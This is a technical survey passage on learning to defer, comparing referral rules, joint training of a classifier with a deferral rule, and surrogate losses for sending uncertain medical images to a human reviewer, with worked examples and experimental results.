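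This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fumera and colleagues set both the single threshold and the five on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy. A single threshold is the special case in which all five are equal, so the best set of five can never do worse on the data used to choose it. Their general theorem, that for every referral rate some set of thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's, follows from the same fact. A practical gain has to appear on new cases, and the test had none. Five thresholds can also fit chance patterns in a sample more closely than one can, which biases the comparison in their favor. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on some of the pixels and measure accuracy on others.

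Using a separate threshold for each label also cannot correct errors in confidence that vary within a label. Suppose the classifier is overconfident only on images from one scanner. An image from that scanner and an image from another scanner with the same predicted label and reported confidence will be treated the same, even when only the first should go to the radiologist.

### Uncertainty about the model's own parameters

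A limited training set leaves many settings of a classifier's parameters plausible, and these settings can give different probabilities for the same image. Bayesian learning averages the probabilities, weighting each setting by how well it fits the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. With equal error costs and a constant referral cost, disagreement among the plausible settings does not by itself change the best decision about whether to refer an image.

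If the system answers "healthy", its probability of being wrong is one minus the weighted average of the probabilities of "healthy" under the plausible settings, however widely those probabilities are spread. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the resulting rule, which is Chow's rule with the averaged probability in place of the true one. The three images below all have an expected loss of 0.25, so the system should refer all three at c = 0.2 and none at c = 0.3.

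| Image | Probability of "healthy" under the plausible models | Average | Expected loss | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 under all | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 under half, 0.55 under half | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 under three quarters, 0.15 under one quarter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The last column shows the *regret*, which Franc and Paplham use for a different aim. It is how much more the system loses than a predictor that knows the right parameters. On image 2 the models disagree on the probability, but all of them favor "healthy", so knowing the right model would not change the answer. On image 3 there is a one in four chance that the right model favors "disease". In that case "disease" would be wrong with probability 0.15 and "healthy" with probability 0.85, so the expected regret of answering "healthy" is 0.25 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.175. A rule that refers when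 the expected regret exceeds 0.1 sends only image 3 to the human.

Regret is the loss difference when the human sees only x but knows the true posterior. Such a reader could not improve on a classifier that already reported 0.60 for the blurred images of group C, so a regret rule would leave those images with the machine. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) makes the same comparison for the logarithmic loss by subtracting the loss that the true posterior would incur. This leaves only the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the conditional risk, and the system refers an image when the divergence exceeds a constant. In group C, a classifier that reports a disease probability of 0.40 has a divergence of 0, and one that reports 0.10 has a divergence of 0.31. With a threshold of 0.2, only the second refers the image, whereas under the ordinary logarithmic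 loss both would refer it at c = 0.6. The 2025 paper also derives a variant that uses the Bhattacharyya divergence and refers fewer cases at matching thresholds. Both versions need the true posterior, so a real system has to approximate them.

Franc and Paplham tested the regret rule on simulated data, where they could calculate every quantity. They fitted cubic curves to noisy points 3,000 times for each training set size. The regret rule had the lowest regret on the cases it kept at every size, as expected of a rule designed for that measure. With few training points, a threshold on the total expected loss did almost as well, because most of that loss came from not knowing the curve. With many points, most of the loss came from noise, and a threshold on the total did no better than a threshold on the noise alone.

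### When disagreement between models should change the decision

Disagreement among the plausible models can matter because it can help predict the human's advantage. A rare implant may confuse the models because they have seen few like it, while the radiologist recognizes it. A blurred image may confuse everyone. If the models' averaged confidence is 0.75 on both images, and the radiologist is right on 95% of cases like the first and 75% of cases like the second, only the first can be worth a review. The rule is still to refer when h(x) − q(x) > c, and disagreement helps estimate h(x).

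It is hard to tell from current data how often this distinction would change a decision. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, treating the shares of the labels as the true posterior. They ranked the methods by how well they picked out cases with high total risk, and again by how well they picked out cases with high regret. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96, because the images with high risk mostly also had high regret. On one set of tree photographs, high risk and high regret coincided less often, and the correlation fell to 0.25. Separate estimates of noise and ignorance could have helped there, but combining them closed only 9% of the gap left by the best single estimate.

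Disagreement also matters when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches reality. The averaged probability can then be wrong, and a wide spread may warn of this. But models that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. Paplhám and colleagues cite an experiment with a known data source in which methods of this type captured only part of the variation between retrained models and none of their common bias. A small spread therefore doesn't prove that the average is right, and the stated probabilities must still be compared with outcomes on labelled cases.

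The averaged probability is also least trustworthy on inputs unlike the training data. Rabanser and Papernot found that the order of cases moved further from the ideal as they corrupted photographs more heavily, and it was also worse on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The best detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the ratio of how common an input is in the new source to how common it was in training. That ratio does not depend on the labels or the losses, so it can flag an unfamiliar image that the classifier classifies correctly. In tests by Paplhám and colleagues, the ranking of methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images was nearly unrelated to their ranking by regret on CIFAR-10H, with correlations of 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to the training images and 0.04 for very different ones.

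A referral can also produce a label that improves the classifier. If the radiologist's answer goes into the next training set and is expected to prevent v(x) errors on later cases, the net cost of the referral is c − v(x). With c = 0.2 and v = 0.06, the confidence threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.86, and the system refers some images that the classifier would keep under Chow's rule. Disagreement on the image itself is a poor guide to v(x), which depends on how many future cases the label would help with. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by selecting images for labelling according to their true regret. On most of their image collections, the retrained classifier did about as well as, or worse than, one retrained with randomly chosen images. The network's ordinary prediction uncertainty was generally a better guide.

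## Training the classifier and the referral rule together

All the rules so far were added to a finished classifier. Training the classifier and the rule together might do better, but only if the model or the data is limited, in which case the classifier could concentrate on the cases it will keep. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the best answer to an input is the label with the highest posterior probability, regardless of who decides the other inputs. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the classifier with the fewest errors on its own is then also the best one for a system with referral.

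### A classifier that cannot fit everything

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw straight lines. In the larger group, the boundary between the labels is complicated and some labels depend on information outside x, but the human is always right. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels well. If the classifier trains on every case, its line will be a compromise between the two groups and will probably not separate the labels well in either. Training should instead ignore the larger group, which the referral rule can send to the human.

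Suppose 600 of 1,000 images come from an old scanner and 400 from a new one, and half of the women in each group are sick. The sick women have the brighter half of the images from the old scanner and the darker half of those from the new one. The classifier multiplies brightness by a weight, adds a constant for each scanner, and answers "disease" if the result is positive. The weight is the same for both scanners, so the classifier can fit only one of them. On the other, it can do no better than give every image the same answer, which is right half the time. The radiologist is right on all the old scanner's images and on 55% of the new scanner's. Referring an image carries no penalty, and the referral rule sees only which scanner took the image.

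| Scanner the classifier fits | Classifier's errors without referral | Best referral | Errors with referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 200 | new scanner's images | 180 |
| new | 300 | old scanner's images | 0 |

Ordinary training produces the first classifier, which makes fewer errors on its own. No referral rule can then reduce the total below 180. The second classifier is better for the team as long as a review costs less than a third as much as an error.

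Okati and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of loss. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until the gradients of all the training cases sum to zero. If the gradients of the referred cases do not sum to zero, neither do those of the cases the model keeps. A small adjustment would then lower the training loss on the kept cases, and any worse predictions on the referred cases would not matter because the human decides them.

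Suppose a model must predict the same diameter for every tumour, and half the tumours average 10 mm and half 20 mm. With squared loss, the best single prediction is 15 mm. If the human measures the larger tumours, the best prediction for the others is 10 mm, which lowers their average squared error by 25 mm². A model that could represent any function would already predict 10 mm for one half and 20 mm for the other, so referral would not change its best predictions.

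Okati and colleagues tested this on 72 artificial data points. The true value follows a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches of the input and a steep one on the other two, but the model can fit only one S-shaped curve. The simulated human's random errors are larger on the gentle stretches.

| Model trained on | Referral rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| all cases | none | 0.0053 |
| all cases | best rule for this model | 0.0020 |
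| the cases it keeps | best rule for the model trained on all cases | 0.0031 |
| the cases it keeps | best rule for this model | 0.0009 |

The human alone would have an expected error of about 0.0038. The specialised model predicts some stretches very accurately and is far off on the others. With a rule made for a different model, it has to decide some cases it never learned and does worse than the ordinary model with its own rule. An operator who retrains either the model or the rule therefore has to refit the other.

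### Referral as an extra class

The system's error count changes in jumps as the parameters change, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that finding the best pair of classifier and referral rule is computationally hard even when both are linear. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the best classifier and the best rule.

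Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats referral as one more class. For K labels, the network has K + 1 outputs, which a function called softmax turns into positive shares that sum to 1. Let z_k be the share of label k and z_R the share of referral. For a training case with true label y, the loss is

−log z_y − log z_R if the human was right, and −log z_y if the human was wrong.

The first term pushes up the share of the true label, and the second pushes up the share of referral on cases the human gets right. Once trained, the system refers a case when the referral share, z_R, is at least as large as the share of every label. Training requires only a record of whether the human was right on each case.

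At a given x, the average loss is −Σ P(k | x) log z_k − h(x) log z_R. Each logarithm has a weight, which is a posterior probability or the human's accuracy, and the weights sum to 1 + h(x). At the minimum, moving a little share from one output to another cannot change the loss, so the ratio of weight to share must be the same for every output. Since the shares sum to 1, this gives

z_k = P(k | x)/(1 + h(x)) and z_R = h(x)/(1 + h(x)).

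All the shares have the same denominator, so z_R is the largest exactly when the human's accuracy is above the confidence. This is the optimal comparison for a review cost of zero. In the screening example, a perfectly trained network would have these outputs:

| Group | Share of "healthy" | Share of "disease" | Share of referral | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.497 | 0.010 | 0.492 | keep |
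| B | 0.051 | 0.455 | 0.495 | refer |
| C | 0.370 | 0.247 | 0.383 | refer |
| D | 0.385 | 0.128 | 0.487 | refer |

The consistency guarantee covers only unlimited models, which gain nothing from joint training. To help limited models specialise, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term of the loss by a factor α on cases that the human gets right. Setting α = 1 gives the consistent loss, while with α = 0 the network learns labels only from the cases the human gets wrong. With α = 0, an unlimited model would have z_R = h(x) and would refer every case on which the human is right more than half the time, including those in group A, where the classifier is more accurate than the human.

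Their first experiment used linear models and artificial data like the two-group example, with 1,000 training cases in each of 200 trials. They compared their method with training two separate models, one to classify and one to predict whether the human is right, and referring a case when the second was more confident. With α = 0, their method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) and matched a system given the groups in advance. With α = 1 or 0.5, it was no better than separate training. The gain therefore came from the inconsistent version of the loss, which let the classifier ignore cases the human could handle.

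### Tests with simulated humans

The later experiments used neural networks and simulated humans. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the human recognised some of the classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training was 1.0 point more accurate than separate training, on average over the number of classes the human knew. With 2,000 training images and a human who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this partly to joint training needing one network instead of two. A system trained with an earlier loss, based on the work of Madras and colleagues, learned never to refer, because the classifier's training loss fell to zero while the human's loss stayed constant.

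In a test with a more realistic human, the answers came from the human labels in CIFAR-10H and were right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3% of images and the separately trained one on 95.1%. But the joint system referred 48% of the images and the separate one 21%, so the gain of 1.2 points took more than twice as much human work. The comparison does not show which method is better at the same referral rate.

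Their experiment on chest X-rays does compare the methods at equal referral rates. The simulated radiologist was always right on images that showed a support device and right on 70% of the others. The task was to detect five conditions, and the researchers varied the referral rate from 0 to 100%. Joint training's highest area under the ROC curve was 0.016 to 0.043 above that of separate training, depending on the condition. Separate training beat a plain confidence threshold, except when the radiologist was equally accurate on every image, in which case the two did equally well. The network learned with the ordinary loss for three passes through the data and with the joint loss only for the fourth.

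On tweets that might be hate speech, joint and separate training reached similar accuracy. For example, joint training reached 92.9% and separate training 92.4% with a simulated human who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. The experiment also measured the gap between the rates at which tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged. This gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a human who was 90% accurate on both kinds of tweet, but 0.45 when the separately trained system combined the two.

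### Human accuracies above 1

Solving the optimum for human accuracy gives h(x) = z_R/(1 − z_R). For group D this is 0.487/0.513 = 0.95, the correct value. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so z_R should never exceed 1/2, but softmax allows any value up to 1. If an imperfectly trained network gave group D a referral share of 0.55, the implied accuracy would be 1.22. The formula also multiplies small errors in z_R by about four when z_R is near 1/2.

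Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often a network's outputs imply that the human's accuracy is above 1. Their simulated human was right on 75% of the images in five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of those in the other five. The network's outputs implied an accuracy above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even with these values capped at 1, the implied and actual accuracies differed by 7.6 percentage points on average.

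When reviews are free, the referral decision depends only on the order of the shares, so such values may do little harm. With a review cost or a referral limit, the decision depends on the size of h(x) − q(x), and a false accuracy can send the wrong cases to the human. The implied accuracy is also useless to a doctor who wants to know how far to trust a referred diagnosis.

To fix this, Verma and Nalisnick replace the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. Each of the first K predicts whether its label is the true one, and the last predicts whether the human is right. The last classifier's output lies between 0 and 1 by construction. Their loss is also consistent, and it reduced the calibration error from 7.6 to 3.0 points in the same experiment. However, the label probabilities no longer sum to 1.

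*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the estimate has no upper limit whenever the loss treats the referral output in the same way as the label outputs, so the softmax itself is not the cause. The paper's own loss keeps a softmax for the labels and scales the referral output separately. The paper compares the three losses on CIFAR-100, with a simulated human who was right on 75% of the images in 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest.

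| Loss | Error | Images referred | Error if at most 10% can be referred | Calibration error for human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 24.1% | 40% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Verma and Nalisnick | 22.8% | 20% | 27.2% | 6.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | 22.5% | 7% | 22.5% | 5.6% |

When the human was right on 94% of the images in those classes, all three errors were between 18.7% and 19.6%, but Mozannar and Sontag's loss referred 60% of the images and Cao and colleagues' loss referred only 15%. The fourth column matters if staffing might change, because a classifier trained alongside a human can be poor on the cases she usually takes, and its errors then rise steeply when she has less time.

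Another fault appears when the loss includes a review cost. Mozannar and Sontag's general recipe gives each output a weight equal to the highest cost among all the options minus that output's own cost. If c = 0.1 and the human was wrong, the true label costs 0, each wrong label 1 and referral 1.1, so the true label gets a weight of 1.1 and each wrong label gets 0.1. With 100 labels, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 9.9. Even if the label is certain and the human is always wrong on this input, the best share for the true label is 1.1/11 = 0.10, against 0.009 for each wrong one. The true label still has the largest share, so the loss is consistent, but an imperfect network can easily confuse labels when all the shares are this small. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), Narasimhan and colleagues discovered this fault and correct for it after training, while Liu and colleagues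 changed the loss itself.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, separate classifying cases from predicting whether the human is right. With one human, their loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a separate yes-or-no loss for the human's correctness. Minimising it recovers both the posterior probabilities and the human's accuracy. But the classification part now gives every case equal weight, however accurate the human is. Apart from any effect through layers that the two tasks share, the classifier no longer specialises, which was the original reason for training it together with the referral rule.

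### Training only on the cases the classifier keeps

Okati and colleagues' algorithm makes the classifier specialise directly. It needs a referral limit b and training cases that each have a known label and a recorded human answer.

1. Train a classifier on all the cases.
2. For each training case, subtract the human's loss from the classifier's.
3. Rank the cases by this difference and set aside those with the largest differences, up to a share b. Cases on which the classifier already has the lower loss always stay.
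4. Continue training the classifier on the remaining cases only.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Train a second model to predict from x whether the final ranking would refer a case.

The second model is needed because the ranking uses the true label and the human's answer, neither of which is available for a new patient. In use, the system refers a case when the second model's output exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data.

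If the training steps are small enough, each round lowers the total loss, but the process can stop at a division of work that is not the best. In the two-scanner example, the ordinary classifier is perfect on the old scanner's images, so a rule that compares expected errors by scanner refers the new scanner's images. Retraining on the old scanner's images changes nothing, and the total stays at 180 errors, although a different division would produce none.

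Ranking by observed losses can also distort the classifier's probabilities when labels are uncertain. Group C has 200 blurred images, 80 of them from sick women, and the classifier answers "healthy" for all 200. If the radiologist gave the right answer for 50 of the sick women, those images have the largest observed differences in loss, and the algorithm sets them aside first. Only 30 of the 150 images left for training are from sick women, so the classifier would learn a disease probability of 0.20 instead of 0.40. This problem is largely absent from Okati and colleagues' data because each case has one fixed label.

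On the tweets and galaxy photographs, one of their four competitors combined an ordinary classifier with a second model that imitated the best referral rule for that classifier. It differs from the full algorithm only in how the classifier was trained, so it gives the clearest test of joint training. The full algorithm's lowest error was below this competitor's on both data sets. Verma and Nalisnick later ran the algorithm on the same two sources of data, and their one-vs-all loss did better on both. However, their simulated human answers came from a model's predictions, so the two comparisons do not match exactly.

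### Adding referral to a finished classifier

Many organisations cannot retrain the classifier, because it is a large model that somebody else built or because training costs too much. They can instead fit only a referral rule, as Jitkrittum and colleagues do. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one human and no review cost, the only useful training cases are those on which exactly one of the classifier and the human is right. On all other cases, referral doesn't change whether the answer is correct. The task is then to predict from x which of the two is right, which is ordinary two-label classification.

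Soen and colleagues instead give each held-out case two weights, one that falls as the classifier's loss rises and one that falls as the human's loss rises. A small model then learns to tell the cases weighted for the classifier from the same cases weighted for the human. Its output gives the *density ratio*, which is the average classifier weight at x divided by the average human weight at x. The system refers cases with a low ratio.

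With the error count as the loss and the setting that Soen and colleagues used in their experiments, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.135. In group D, the classifier's average weight is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.135 ≈ 0.78 and the human's is about 0.96, so the ratio is 0.82, compared with 0.93 for group B, 0.97 for C and 1.01 for A. These ratios rank the groups in the same order as the loss differences. Without a review cost, a threshold of 1 refers exactly the groups on which the human is more accurate.

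The two orders can differ in other examples. If the classifier is right on 20% of cases and the human on 30%, the ratio is 0.78. If the classifier is right on 80% and the human on 90%, the ratio is 0.91, although the loss difference is 0.10 both times. Soen and colleagues prove that, for error counts, suitable choices of the two weightings remove this discrepancy at any one review cost. They used equal weightings in their main experiments and still got good results over a range of referral rates. With their method, an operator can change the referral rate by moving the threshold, whereas Okati and colleagues' algorithm trains a new classifier for each referral limit.

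On clean data, this method did about as well as a plain confidence threshold. Keeping the classifier fixed also gives up the gain in the two-scanner example, but that gain depends on the classifier being too limited to fit both scanners. A large network that has already learned both gains little from ignoring one.

### The human answers each method needs

| Method | Human answers needed | When its rule becomes a confidence threshold |
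|---|---|---|
| confidence threshold | none for a given threshold; overall accuracy to calculate a − c | always |
| Mozannar and Sontag | right or wrong on every training case, measured or predicted | the human is equally accurate on every case |
| Okati and colleagues | the human's loss on every training case, ideally from several people | the human's expected loss is the same on every case |
| Jitkrittum and colleagues and Soen and colleagues | answers on a held-out set, with the classifier unchanged | nothing in the rule's inputs predicts when the human is right |

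The third column describes only the referral rule. Even when human accuracy is constant, joint training can produce a different classifier, because a limited model may do better on the easy cases if it ignores the hard ones. The system then applies a confidence threshold to a classifier that is accurate only on cases above that threshold.

Few organisations have a human answer for every training case. In their experiment with real people's labels, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images. They used these to train a model to predict where the human would err, then used its predictions to fill in the missing records for the 50,000 other training images. Since the human was right 95.2% of the time, the 5,000 images contained only about 240 mistakes to learn from. The more accurate the human, the more answers it takes to learn where she errs. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors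 that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with active learning, in which the system chooses which cases to ask a human about.
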